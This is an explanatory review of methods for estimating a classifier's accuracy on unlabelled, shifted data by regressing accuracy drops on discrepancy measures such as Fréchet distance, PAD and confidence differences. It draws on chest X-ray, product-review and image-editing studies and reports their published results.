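# Estimating a model's accuracy on unlabelled data from how far the data have shifted

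## The problem and the regression method

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, and its accuracy is the share of inputs it sorts correctly. Measuring accuracy requires someone to label each input with its correct class. Label-free accuracy estimation is the attempt to find a classifier's accuracy without these labels.

Suppose a hospital buys a classifier that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. The developer measured 90 per cent accuracy on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training images. The hospital has thousands of X-rays from its own scanners and patients, but no confirmed diagnosis for any of them, and it needs to know how often the classifier will be right on them. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) motivate their work with a similar example in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*.

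The obvious way to estimate a model's accuracy on new images is to label some of them. Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, want hospitals to do this before they switch a tool on, but they call ground truth a practical bottleneck because a reliable label may take a panel of experts, a pathology result or months of follow-up. Where software signs off normal X-rays by itself, there is no radiologist's report to check it against, so *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random selection. Labelling a random sample is a strong alternative to estimating accuracy from the shift in the data. If the true accuracy is 80 per cent, an estimate from two hundred labelled images will fall within about 5.5 percentage points of it nineteen times in twenty. But every new site and scanner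 upgrade requires a new sample. Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, describe the same problem with language software, where continuous labelling is slow and expensive and the data may drift only gradually.

### Base, target and the kinds of shift

The base distribution is the one the model learned from, and held-out labelled data from it are available. The target distribution is the new one, here the buyer's X-rays, for which only unlabelled data are available. The accuracy gap is accuracy on base data minus accuracy on target data. A model that scores 0.90 on base data and 0.78 at the new hospital has a gap of 0.12, and a model that does better on the new data has a negative gap. If the target contains only some of the base classes, Guillory and colleagues compute both accuracies on the shared classes, so that the change in classes does not itself affect the gap.

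Write x for an image and y for its true class. Elsahar and Gallé sort shifts by which probability moves:

- Covariate shift changes P(x) and leaves P(y | x) alone. For example, the new hospital has a different make of scanner, a common cause according to *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024).
- Label shift changes P(y) and leaves P(x | y) alone. For example, pneumonia is commoner among the new hospital's patients but looks the same on film.
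- Concept shift changes P(y | x) and leaves P(x) alone. For example, two health centres grade the same image by different scales, a case that Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe.

Changes in prevalence can be very large. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) assembled chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2 per cent were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health, though the two collections surely differed in other ways too. Suppose a classifier is right on 70 per cent of pneumonia images and 95 per cent of the rest, from either source. Its overall accuracy would be about 95 per cent at the lower prevalence and 86 per cent at the higher.

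These categories overlap, and writers define them differently. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) is proportional to P(x | y) times P(y), so label shift normally changes P(y | x) as well. For example, a doubtful shadow is more likely to be pneumonia where pneumonia is common. Writers also disagree about how to classify differences between scanners. Castro and colleagues reserve "population shift", their nearest equivalent of covariate shift, for differences in the patients. They put scanners and imaging protocols under "acquisition shift", because these change how the same anatomy appears in the image. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) adds conditional shift, in which P(x | y) changes because, for instance, a tumour looks different in another population. Shifts can also happen over time. In an example from *CheXstray* (2022), a model that predicts death from COVID on chest radiographs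 becomes outdated as treatment improves. Real shifts often combine several types, and a hospital with no labels has little means of telling which ones are present.

### What the model gives without labels

Although the new X-rays have no labels, the hospital can still run the classifier on them and keep everything it computes. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, layer by layer. The activations of an inner layer, usually the last before the output, are the image's features, and the space they live in is the feature space. In the chest X-ray networks that Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, examine, each image has 1,024 of them. The output layer multiplies the feature vector h by a matrix W and adds an offset b, which gives one raw score, or logit, per class: z = Wh + b. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive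 numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The model predicts the class with the largest probability p, and that probability is its softmax confidence. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the confidence is 0.67. Average confidence is the mean confidence over a dataset. The class probabilities make up the prediction space.

A dataset's features can shift without changing the classifier's predictions. Since the final layer's weight matrix W has far fewer rows than columns, the feature vector h can move any distance in some directions without changing any logit. Badea and colleagues construct such shifts to distinguish shifts that a monitor can detect from shifts that harm the classifier. A drift alarm by itself is therefore a poor guide to accuracy.

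Confidence looks like a shortcut. If the model assigns 0.8 to its predictions on average, perhaps it is right 80 per cent of the time. This follows if the model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that among all the predictions it makes with confidence p, a fraction p are correct:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Here Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. Averaging both sides over the dataset gives accuracy on the left and average confidence on the right. These averages can be equal even when the equation does not hold at each confidence level. For example, a model may be right on 80 per cent of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.6, and on 70 per cent of an equal number to which it gives 0.9. Its accuracy and average confidence are both 0.75, but neither confidence level matches the model's accuracy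 on those images.

Modern networks tend to be overconfident, and *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) still starts from this problem. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds accuracy on the same dataset. Correcting it is also called calibration. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one number T before the softmax. Elsahar and Gallé choose the T that makes the true labels of held-out base data most probable. With T = 2, the confidence in the example above falls from 0.67 to 0.51, and the predicted class stays the same. But T is chosen using labels from the base distribution, so a model that is calibrated on base data may still be overconfident on shifted data.

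### The regression, step by step

The regression method needs only a number that varies regularly with the accuracy gap. It fits the relationship between the two on datasets where the gap is known, so neither confidence nor any other raw quantity has to equal accuracy.

1. Choose a discrepancy S, a single number that says how far another dataset differs from the base data and that takes no labels from that other dataset. A simple one averages the feature vectors of each dataset and takes the distance between the two averages. The Fréchet distance, which Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, adopt, also compares how the features spread and vary together. Difference of confidences, from Guillory and colleagues, is average confidence on base data minus average confidence on target data.
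2. Gather several fitting sets, which are shifted datasets with labels. Run the model on each, and record both S and the true accuracy gap.
3. Fit the line gap = w1·S + w0 by least squares, which means choosing the slope w1 and the intercept w0 that make the sum of squared differences between the line and the recorded gaps as small as possible.
4. Compute S for the unlabelled target data.
5. Read the predicted gap off the line and subtract it from base accuracy.

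Suppose four fitting sets have discrepancies of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and gaps of 0.05, 0.08, 0.13 and 0.16. Least squares gives w1 = 0.038 and w0 = 0.01. If the hospital's own X-rays have S = 3.5, the predicted gap is 0.038 × 3.5 + 0.01 = 0.143, and with a base accuracy of 0.90 the estimate is 0.757. The same calculation would give an estimate of 0.548 for S = 9, even though no fitting set has a discrepancy near 9.

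The original papers contain two variations on this method. Guillory and colleagues write in one place of adding the predicted difference to base accuracy, but they define the gap as base minus target, so it has to be subtracted. Deng and Zheng fit accuracy instead of the gap, so their line slopes downwards. For one model with one base accuracy, fitting the gap and fitting accuracy give the same line: target accuracy = (base accuracy − w0) − w1·S.

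The method has three ingredients. Labelled base data supply the accuracy from which the gap is subtracted, and the reference point for S. Unlabelled target data supply the new S, and there must be enough of them for S to settle down; the result is one figure for the whole collection and does not tell a doctor which X-rays the model got wrong. The labelled fitting sets are the expensive part. Elsahar and Gallé use labelled datasets that already exist in other domains, and admit that having several is a real cost. Deng and Zheng, who need hundreds, manufacture them: they take labelled images that the model has not trained on, replace the backgrounds, rotate or recolour the pictures, and keep the labels, since a rotated dog is still a dog. Edits of this kind are synthetic shifts. Natural shifts come from how or where people collected the data, as at the new hospital. (Deng and Zheng call the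 collection of fitting sets a meta-set. Guillory and colleagues call them calibration sets, which has nothing to do with calibrating confidence.)

Li and colleagues object that distance-based methods need the base data for every new estimate, or a separate regression model, or both. Needing the base data is a practical difficulty in medicine, where a developer may be unable to give patients' X-rays to a customer. How much this matters depends on the shift measure S. The Fréchet distance needs only the mean and covariance of the base features, and difference of confidences needs only a single average. The developer could ship either with the model. A measure that involves training a second classifier to tell base images from target images needs the base images, or at least their features.

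The method depends on the relation between S and the gap on the fitting sets also holding on the target. Deng and Zheng say that in their version, the edits have to approximate real-world variation. They give the example of a test set whose classes are entirely different from the ones the model knows. The regression will still return an accuracy for such a set, but it will be wrong.

### Two straight lines that look alike

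The straight line in the regression method is easy to confuse with another one found in work on distribution shift. The regression method uses a single model and plots each dataset as a point, with discrepancy on the horizontal axis and accuracy gap on the vertical. The other plot uses a single pair of datasets, one base and one target, and each point is a model, with its base accuracy on the horizontal axis and its target accuracy on the vertical.

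The line across models and the line across datasets predict different things. Suppose every model loses exactly ten points of accuracy in moving from hospital A to hospital B. A plot of the models' accuracies at the two hospitals is then a perfect straight line, which predicts how a new model from A will do at B but not how any model will do at hospital C. Fitting this line also requires the accuracies of several models at B, and therefore labels from B, unless something else can replace them (one proposal uses how often the models disagree with each other). A hospital with one purchased classifier and no labels therefore can't use this method. It can use the line across datasets, but that line is fitted to the features and confidences of one classifier, so a replacement classifier needs a new fit. For the same reason, a plot that pools several models may show no clear trend even though each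 model's points fit a line of their own reasonably well.

*Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers a further task, in which a hospital has to choose between several chest X-ray models without labels. A correct ranking is enough for this choice, even if every estimated accuracy is too high.

### Scoring the estimates

Studies of these methods report two sorts of score, and they can disagree badly. Correlation measures how well the discrepancy tracks the gap. Pearson's coefficient r measures how close points (x, y) lie to a straight line:

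$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Pearson's coefficient runs from −1, when the points lie exactly on a falling line, to 1, when they lie exactly on a rising line. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to the ranks of the values, so it equals 1 whenever one quantity always increases with the other, even if the relation is not a straight line. For example, four datasets with discrepancies of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and gaps of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30 have a Spearman correlation of exactly 1 and a Pearson correlation of about 0.83.

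Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average absolute difference between the estimated and true accuracy. Root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root, which gives large errors more weight. For example, four errors of 0.05 give an MAE and RMSE of 0.05, while three errors of 0.01 and one of 0.17 give the same MAE but an RMSE of 0.085. Both measures are hard to interpret without a baseline. Guillory and colleagues compare their results with the error from assuming no gap, and Elsahar and Gallé compare theirs with the error from always predicting the average drop on the fitting sets.

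The hospital needs a small error, and a high correlation does not guarantee one, because correlation is unaffected by offset and scale. Suppose the method predicts gaps of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 for three hospitals where the true gaps are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. Both correlations are 1, but every accuracy estimate is ten points too high. A wrong slope can also cause large errors despite a perfect correlation. Suppose the gap grows by 0.04 per unit of S on blurred and noisy images but by 0.08 on X-rays from elsewhere, and each group of points forms a perfect line. A regression fitted on the first group will then predict half the true gap on the second. Guillory and colleagues make the general point in their supplement that a best-fit line through the target datasets is fitted using target accuracies, which are not available to the regression that has to make the prediction.

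Even on the points used to fit the line, r depends on how widely the gaps are spread. The typical distance from a least-squares line is the standard deviation of the gaps times the square root of 1 − r². With r = 0.95, that distance is about six percentage points if the standard deviation is 0.20, and about one and a half if it is 0.05.

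## Telling domains apart: review and tagging models in text

Online shops sort their reviews by product, and each review comes with a star rating that can serve as its label. Reviews therefore give researchers dozens of labelled domains with almost no labelling work, which suits a method that needs labelled fitting sets. Elsahar and Gallé used them in 2019 for sentiment analysis, in which a classifier decides whether a review is positive or negative. They also tried part-of-speech tagging, in which a model marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Their most accurate discrepancy on reviews comes from training a second classifier to guess which domain a text belongs to, and it is larger when the guessing is easier.

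### Turning a classifier's error into a distance

The basic version is the proxy A-distance, or PAD, which was already more than a decade old. It takes four steps:

1. Collect equal numbers of texts from the base and target domains, and label each text with the domain it came from.
2. Train a domain classifier to predict that label from the text.
3. Measure its error ε, the share of texts it assigns to the wrong domain, on texts held back from training. (A large network could memorise its training texts and reach zero error on any two collections.)
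4. Compute PAD = 1 − 2ε.

If the two domains look the same, the classifier can do no better than chance, so ε is 0.5 and PAD is 0. If it makes no errors, PAD is 1. Suppose it labels 90 per cent of the base texts and 20 per cent of the target texts as "base". Its error is the average of 10 and 20 per cent, or 0.15, and PAD is 0.70, which is also the difference between 90 and 20 per cent. PAD approximates the H-divergence, which is twice the largest such difference that any classifier in a chosen family can achieve. Some papers keep the factor of two, so their scale runs from 0 to 2. Finding the best classifier in the family is intractable, so PAD is calculated from the one that training produces. The H-divergence comes from a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues that puts an upper limit on target error.

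PAD does not depend on the task. Elsahar and Gallé give the example of a program that picks out names in newsgroup posts. A "To:" line strongly indicates which domain a post comes from, but it arguably doesn't affect whether the program finds the names. PAD would be high, and a regression on it could predict a drop in accuracy that doesn't occur.

Their remedy, PAD*, gives the domain classifier the task model's features instead of the text. They train the task model on base data as usual, freeze every layer up to the last hidden one, and train the domain classifier on the vectors from that layer, keeping the same formula. The difference between "blender" and "paperback" matters little for judging sentiment. If training has removed it from the features, the domain classifier can't use it, and PAD* will be lower than PAD. On the reviews, PAD ran from roughly 0.65 to 1 and PAD* from roughly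 0.5 to 0.9. Training may not remove every irrelevant difference, though, and a domain classifier can also detect shifts in the features that change no prediction.

Elsahar and Gallé compared these distances with two other kinds of discrepancy. Reverse classification accuracy (RCA) tests whether the model's predictions on the target texts are good enough to train another model. The task model labels the target texts, and a new model of the same design is trained on those labels. RCA is the original model's accuracy on held-out base data minus the new model's. Training on predicted labels lowers accuracy somewhat even when nothing has shifted, so a variant, RCA*, replaces the original model in this subtraction with one trained on predicted labels for base texts. CONF is the drop in average confidence that Guillory and colleagues later called difference of confidences, and CONF_CALIB is the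 same drop after temperature scaling.

### Results on reviews and tagging

The review data cover 23 domains, made up of 21 Amazon product categories, Yelp and the film site IMDB. Reviews with one to three stars count as negative, and those with four or five count as positive. Training a model on each domain and testing it on every other one gives 23 × 22 = 506 pairs. The tagging data cover eight domains of about 4,000 English sentences each, which gives 56 pairs. The models were bidirectional LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network common before transformers. For each pair, Elsahar and Gallé fitted the line on the remaining domains and compared the predicted drop in accuracy with the true one. The baseline prediction is the average drop on the fitting sets.

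The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points, with the largest error in brackets. The last column shows results from a further test on the reviews, in which every text has a tag showing which of the two domains it comes from.

| Measure | Reviews | Tagging | Reviews with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop (baseline) | 5.20 (12.77) | 1.06 (1.67) | 4.35 (10.79) |
| RCA | 2.88 (7.17) | 1.08 (1.58) | 3.63 (9.56) |
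| RCA* | 2.92 (7.42) | 1.05 (1.42) | 3.67 (8.44) |
| CONF | 2.85 (8.86) | 0.89 (1.75) | 2.88 (5.50) |
| CONF_CALIB | 2.67 (8.13) | 1.12 (1.83) | 2.81 (5.48) |
| PAD | 2.51 (8.16) | 1.24 (1.70) | 4.35 (10.79) |
| PAD* | 2.15 (4.64) | 0.89 (0.99) | 4.60 (10.77) |
| All measures together | 2.22 (5.02) | 1.03 (1.78) | 3.02 (5.88) |

On reviews, PAD* cuts the baseline's error by more than half, and its largest error is about half of CONF's. Its average error is only 0.7 points lower than CONF's, though, and CONF needs no extra training. The tagging results are much weaker. Elsahar and Gallé write that all their measures improve significantly on the baseline, but by their own figures RCA, CONF_CALIB and PAD do slightly worse than it on tagging. PAD* and CONF tie at an error of 0.89 points, against 1.06 for the baseline. The baseline's error is already so small that a regression has little left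 to predict, and each regression line is fitted to only six domains.

When Elsahar and Gallé plotted all 506 review pairs together, the drop in accuracy rose with each measure overall, but the points for each base domain followed their own trend. They therefore did not report an overall correlation and fitted a separate line for each trained model. A single line would fit poorly even for PAD, which doesn't depend on the task model. PAD is the same in both directions between books and kitchenware, but the two drops in accuracy can differ.

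Few users will have 21 other labelled domains. Elsahar and Gallé refitted the lines on random subsets of the domains, five times for each size, and judged the error acceptable with as few as three. But three points are the minimum for checking whether a line fits, and one unusual domain among them could change its slope a lot.

### A difference that does not matter to the task

Elsahar and Gallé designed the tag test to make measures that depend on telling domains apart fail. They put one tag at the start of every base review and a different tag at the start of every target review. The tags have nothing to do with sentiment, but they make it trivial to classify reviews by domain.

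PAD became 1 for every pair. With no variation in the discrepancy there is no slope to fit, and the best the regression can do is predict the average drop. This is why PAD's errors in the last column are identical to the baseline's. CONF barely changed, from 2.85 to 2.88. (The baseline itself moved from 5.20 to 4.35 when they reran the experiment, so small differences between the two columns mean little.)

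PAD* was expected to hold up in this test, but it did worse than the baseline. Elsahar and Gallé found that it breaks down badly only in very shallow models. In models of depth two it stayed close to 1 for every pair, as PAD did, but in models of depth five it varied again. They suggest that higher layers learn to ignore the tag. But every review in the task model's training data carries the same base tag, so nothing in training pushes the model to ignore an unfamiliar one. The test is artificial, but real text often contains similar features, such as a shop's standard footer or the header of an email. If such differences are likely, CONF looks like the safer choice, provided that the model's owner can access its probabilities. RCA needs only the predicted labels.

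### Distance and difficulty

Elsahar and Gallé tested one family of models on two tasks. In *Domain Divergences*, Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) compared twelve measures over 130 pairs of domains, using DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer. Their tasks were tagging, sentiment analysis and named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations).

One of the twelve, Jensen-Shannon divergence, needs no domain classifier. It compares how often each word w occurs in the two domains. If P and Q are the two sets of word frequencies and M is their average, then

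$$JS(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

This measure is 0 when each word has the same frequency in both domains and 1 when the domains share no words. Its correlation with the drop was 0.41 on tagging, 0.48 on entity recognition and 0.71 on sentiment. The correlations for PAD were 0.48, 0.43 and 0.54. No measure had the highest correlation on all three tasks, and the popular cosine distance was close to useless, with correlations of 0.02, 0.22 and −0.01.

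These correlations are modest for estimating accuracy. If they are Pearson coefficients, predicting the accuracy drops with a correlation of 0.48 leaves errors about 88 per cent as large as the spread of the drops, and 0.71 leaves about 70 per cent. Some of the weakness may come from pooling models that each have a different linear relationship between shift and accuracy drop. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues point to another possible cause, that a dataset is not the same thing as a domain. They computed silhouette scores, which are positive when texts lie closer to their own dataset than to the nearest other one. Nearly all the scores were slightly negative, so many texts would fit as well or better in a neighbouring dataset.

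In a larger study, *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) found that distance was almost unrelated to the drop on some tasks. They tested 21 models on seven tasks, with more than 14,000 domain shifts in all. Some of the models were smaller ones fine-tuned on the base domain. Others were large language models, such as GPT-4, given a few examples from the base domain in the prompt ("few-shot"). The table shows Spearman correlations between Jensen-Shannon divergence and the drop, averaged over models.

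| Task | Average drop, fine-tuned | Correlation, fine-tuned | Correlation, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 3.45 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment towards particular aspects | 22.99 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Inference between sentences | 2.72 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Question answering | 0.60 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Question generation | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Summarization | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Title generation | 1.24 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

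Only the two sentiment tasks show a useful correlation, and only for fine-tuned models. Calderon and colleagues attribute this to the drop combining two effects. Suppose a model scores 90 on its base domain A and 75 on domain B, while a model trained on B scores only 80 there. Of the 15 points lost, ten come from B being harder and five, which they call the target drop, come from training on A instead of B. Jensen-Shannon divergence tracks the target drop better than the full drop, with a correlation of 0.73 on sentiment analysis and 0.38 on title generation. The difference in difficulty correlates with the full drop at between 0.51 and 0.98 for the fine-tuned models. Part of this correlation arises because both quantities include the score on A, but the result fits the rest of the evidence.

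This is a problem for the regression method, because it has to predict the full drop in accuracy, and measuring the target domain's difficulty requires target labels. Word counts are a poor guide to difficulty. A model's confidence may be a better one, since a model can be unsure about a hard text made of familiar words. Distance measures may also look better on product reviews than they would elsewhere, if judging a toaster review is about as hard as judging a camera review.

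### Lowering the distance by training

Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2021), in *UDALM*, found no correlation between A-distance and performance on the target. They used the twelve pairs formed by four Amazon domains and trained the language model BERT in four ways. They measured the distance by training a support vector machine, a simpler classifier, to separate 2,000 base texts from 2,000 target texts by their BERT features.

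Ordinary fine-tuning on base data gave an average target accuracy of 89.9 per cent. Adversarial training, which pushes the model towards features that a domain classifier cannot use to tell the domains apart, reduced the distance between domains but lowered accuracy to 87.7 per cent. Continuing BERT's pretraining on unlabelled target text before fine-tuning reduced the distance by a similar amount and raised accuracy to 90.8 per cent. The paper's own method, which also continues this pretraining during fine-tuning, reached 91.7 per cent, with a distance not much smaller than that of ordinary fine-tuning.

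This result does not show that the regression fails, because it compares four training methods, each averaged over the same twelve pairs, whereas the regression compares datasets for a single fixed model. Distance could rank the datasets perfectly for each of the four models and still fail to rank the models. The experiment does rule out carrying a line over from one model to another based on the distances alone. It is also a reason for caution with models trained to make domains look alike, because a small distance then reflects the training objective and may come with distorted features and worse accuracy.

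### Large language models

The base domain of a large language model is not obvious, since its training text covers so much. Broad pretraining also seems to weaken the link between distance and performance. In *EnSiTa* (2026), a trilingual benchmark for machine translation, the divergence between two domains correlated at −0.56 with the translation score of a plain transformer, but the effect was less visible in pretrained models.

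Measures of distance also disagree more on natural shifts than on constructed ones. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compared five measures of similarity between text collections, including a close relative of PAD, as predictors of the benefit of including specialised text in pretraining, rather than of accuracy on a new domain. When the experimenters varied the overlap with Japanese text in a controlled way, every measure's correlation with this benefit was above 0.85 in absolute value. On three real collections, of music, chemistry and mathematical proofs, the measures disagreed about which was closest to general text.

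In *DA-Pred*, Afzal, Matthes and Fabbri (2025) applied the regression idea to summarization by Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model. They used 14 datasets from six domains, including medicine, law and news. For each pair of datasets, they recorded several distances, two measures of how complex the target text is, and the quality of the model's summaries on the base dataset. They then used regression to predict the change in quality. Ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large slopes, explained 92 per cent of the variance.

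That figure probably overstates the method's accuracy. The change in quality is the difference between base and target quality, and base quality is also an input, so some of the prediction is automatic. The eight inputs that the selection procedure chose most often were all scores on the base dataset, and none was a distance. The 392 data points also come from the same 14 datasets, so unless the cross-validation held out whole datasets, the training data included other pairs containing each test dataset. A check on four new collections is more persuasive. The predicted changes were 0.02, 0.07, −0.23 and −0.86 on a scale from −1 to 1, and human judges gave 0.1, 0, −0.3 and −0.9. The predictions separate the medical articles, where quality fell sharply, from the rest. But the human averages rest on 25 samples, and agreement between the judges was only 0.4.

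Other recent work on language models predicts whether each answer is right instead of measuring the distance between domains. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) had a second model judge each output of a classifier, and took the share judged correct as the estimated accuracy. They then ranked 15 American cities by how well the classifier spotted offensive tweets, and 15 Amazon categories by how well it judged sentiment. With language models as judges, the rankings agreed better with the true ones than rankings from GPT-4o-mini's average confidence or from a "semantic drift" score. That score compares the classifier's output with the names of the possible labels, so the study did not test the method against PAD or Jensen-Shannon divergence. The rankings were more reliable when accuracy differed more between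 domains, and when the errors the judge predicted matched the classifier's real ones. Adding artificial errors to widen the differences in accuracy raised the rank correlations.

*Entropy Sentinel* (2026) uses the language model's uncertainty instead of a judge. It trains a small classifier on a couple of labelled benchmarks to predict whether an answer is correct from the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over possible next words. The average predicted probability of correctness over an unlabelled benchmark is the accuracy estimate. The labelled benchmarks serve as fitting sets, but the classifier is fitted to single answers rather than whole datasets.

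A predictor of this kind can also fail under a shift, and whether it does seems to depend a good deal on its input. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) found that predictors trained on representations of the question learn which regions of question space are easy, and that what they learn does not transfer to new kinds of question. The average log-probability of the words in the answer, which requires no training, held up much better. This agrees with the tag test, where CONF still worked and the distances did not. Confidence is not reliable in every model, though. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), GPT-4o's average confidence on a task's unlabelled data correlated strongly with its performance on that task, while weaker models' predictions of their own performance hardly correlated with the truth.

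*Operadic consistency* (2026) fits a line across models that relates their accuracy on a dataset to a consistency rate, computed from each model's outputs without labels. When fitted on eleven models, the line predicted a twelfth model's accuracy to within about three percentage points on average. Fitting any line across models requires labels for the dataset in question, so the method saves labelling when there is a new model but not when there is a new dataset.

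Accuracy estimates for new data may also be too high, which is more dangerous than being too low. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) estimated language models' accuracy on altered mathematics problems using a standard statistical correction for observable differences. The estimates were too high even when only surface details such as the numbers had changed, and they were further off when the logic of the problem had changed.

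## Fréchet distance on digits and photographs

Photographs do not come sorted into dozens of labelled domains as product reviews do. Deng and Zheng could find only five real image collections with the same classes as their training data but a different distribution, two of digits and three of everyday objects, and they kept all five for testing. For the regression, they made their own labelled datasets by editing pictures and used the Fréchet distance to measure how far each one had shifted.

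### What the distance measures

The classifier turns each image into a feature vector. Let μ₀ and Σ₀ be the mean and the covariance matrix of these vectors on the training data, and μ and Σ the same quantities on another dataset. The Fréchet distance is

$$FD = \lVert \mu_0 - \mu \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_0 + \Sigma - 2(\Sigma_0\Sigma)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr, the trace, adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The first term is the squared distance between the two average feature vectors, so it grows when the images as a whole have moved in feature space. The second term compares how widely the features vary and which of them rise and fall together, and it is zero when the two covariance matrices are equal. With a single feature the formula reduces to (μ₀ − μ)² + (σ₀ − σ)², where σ is the standard deviation. For example, if a feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on the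 base data, and mean 5 and standard deviation 3 on the new data, the distance is 9 + 4 = 13. Both terms are squares, so a move twice as long counts four times as much.

People who build image generators know the same formula as the Fréchet Inception Distance, which takes its features from a fixed network called Inception-v3. *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning* (2021) explains that this distance assumes the features are Gaussian. Deng and Zheng instead take the features from the last inner layer of the classifier they want to evaluate. This has the same advantage as PAD* had for text, because differences that the classifier has learned to ignore no longer add to the distance. But the formula weights every direction in feature space equally, including those that don't affect the predictions.

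Zilly and colleagues had already linked this distance to accuracy in the title of a 2019 paper, *The Frechet Distance of Training and Test Distribution Predicts the Generalization Gap*. *CAME* (2023), a later work on label-free evaluation, cites that paper. Deng and Zheng added a way to produce as many datasets as needed to fit the regression.

### Three thousand edited datasets

For digits, they trained LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, on MNIST's handwritten digits. For photographs, they adapted ResNet-50, a much larger network pretrained on ImageNet, to 12 classes, such as aeroplane, bird, dog and person, using training images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Each classifier also needed a seed set of labelled images that came from the base distribution but had not been used to train it. They used MNIST's test images for the digit classifier and COCO's validation images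 for the photograph classifier.

To turn the seed set into a fitting set, Deng and Zheng:

1. cut each object out of its background, which is easy for MNIST's black-and-white digits and relies on COCO's existing outlines for the photographs;
2. pick one COCO photograph at random, and put a randomly cropped patch of it behind each object;
3. pick three of six transformations at random (automatic contrast, rotation, colour, brightness, sharpness and translation) and apply them with random strength;
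4. keep the seed labels, run the classifier, and record its accuracy and the Fréchet distance.

Each set takes its backgrounds from a single photograph. If every image had a background from a different photograph, all the sets would contain much the same mixture and would hardly differ in distance. Deng and Zheng made 3,000 sets for digits, using 2,000 to fit the regression and 1,000 to validate it. For photographs they made 1,600, split into 1,000 and 600.

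All the sets for one task contain the same objects in the same proportions, so the regression is fitted without any examples of label shift. This could make its estimates inaccurate on real data. For example, a set of only dogs would have an average feature vector far from the average over all 12 classes, so its Fréchet distance would be large even if the classifier recognised every dog.

Accuracy fell as distance rose across the edited sets. Deng and Zheng report Spearman correlations of −0.912 for digits and −0.908 for photographs. These are much stronger than the correlations between distance and accuracy drop in most of the text studies, but the comparison is unfair. Each image correlation comes from a single model and from datasets made by applying one procedure to one seed set, whereas the text studies used texts that people had written for different purposes.

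### Results on real images

The two real digit collections were SVHN, which has house numbers photographed from the street, and USPS, which has scanned digits from American mail. The photographs came from Pascal, Caltech and ImageNet, restricted to the 12 classes. Deng and Zheng compared three kinds of estimate. One is the straight line fitted to the Fréchet distance. Another is a neural network that receives the distance together with the mean vector and a compressed form of the covariance matrix. The last needs no fitting sets at all: it counts a prediction as correct if its confidence is above a threshold chosen by hand, and takes the share of such predictions as the accuracy. (Later methods learn the threshold from base data.)

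The table gives the true and estimated accuracies in per cent, with the root mean squared error for each task.

| Dataset | True accuracy | Straight line | Neural network | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 25.46 | 26.28 | 27.52 | 10.09 | 7.97 | 7.03 |
| USPS | 64.08 | 50.14 | 64.11 | 43.60 | 37.22 | 32.94 |
| RMSE, digits | | 9.87 | 1.46 | 18.11 | 22.66 | 25.59 |
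| Pascal | 86.13 | 83.87 | 87.76 | 88.34 | 84.32 | 78.61 |
| Caltech | 93.40 | 79.77 | 89.39 | 93.28 | 90.78 | 87.71 |
| ImageNet | 88.83 | 83.19 | 91.82 | 90.17 | 86.50 | 81.33 |
| RMSE, photographs | | 8.62 | 3.04 | 1.49 | 2.28 | 6.96 |

The straight-line fit's estimate was within one percentage point of the true accuracy on SVHN, where the classifier got about three quarters of the images wrong. Its estimate for USPS was almost 14 points too low. The neural network did much better on both tasks, and its estimate for USPS was nearly exact.

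On photographs, though, a threshold of 0.7 beat both regressions. Deng and Zheng object that nobody could have known to choose 0.7 without labels for the target data. The same threshold gave an error of 18 points on digits, and raising it to 0.9 increased the error on photographs from 1.49 to 6.96. Their objection to the threshold as a method is fair, but a threshold of 0.8 also beat both regressions on photographs.

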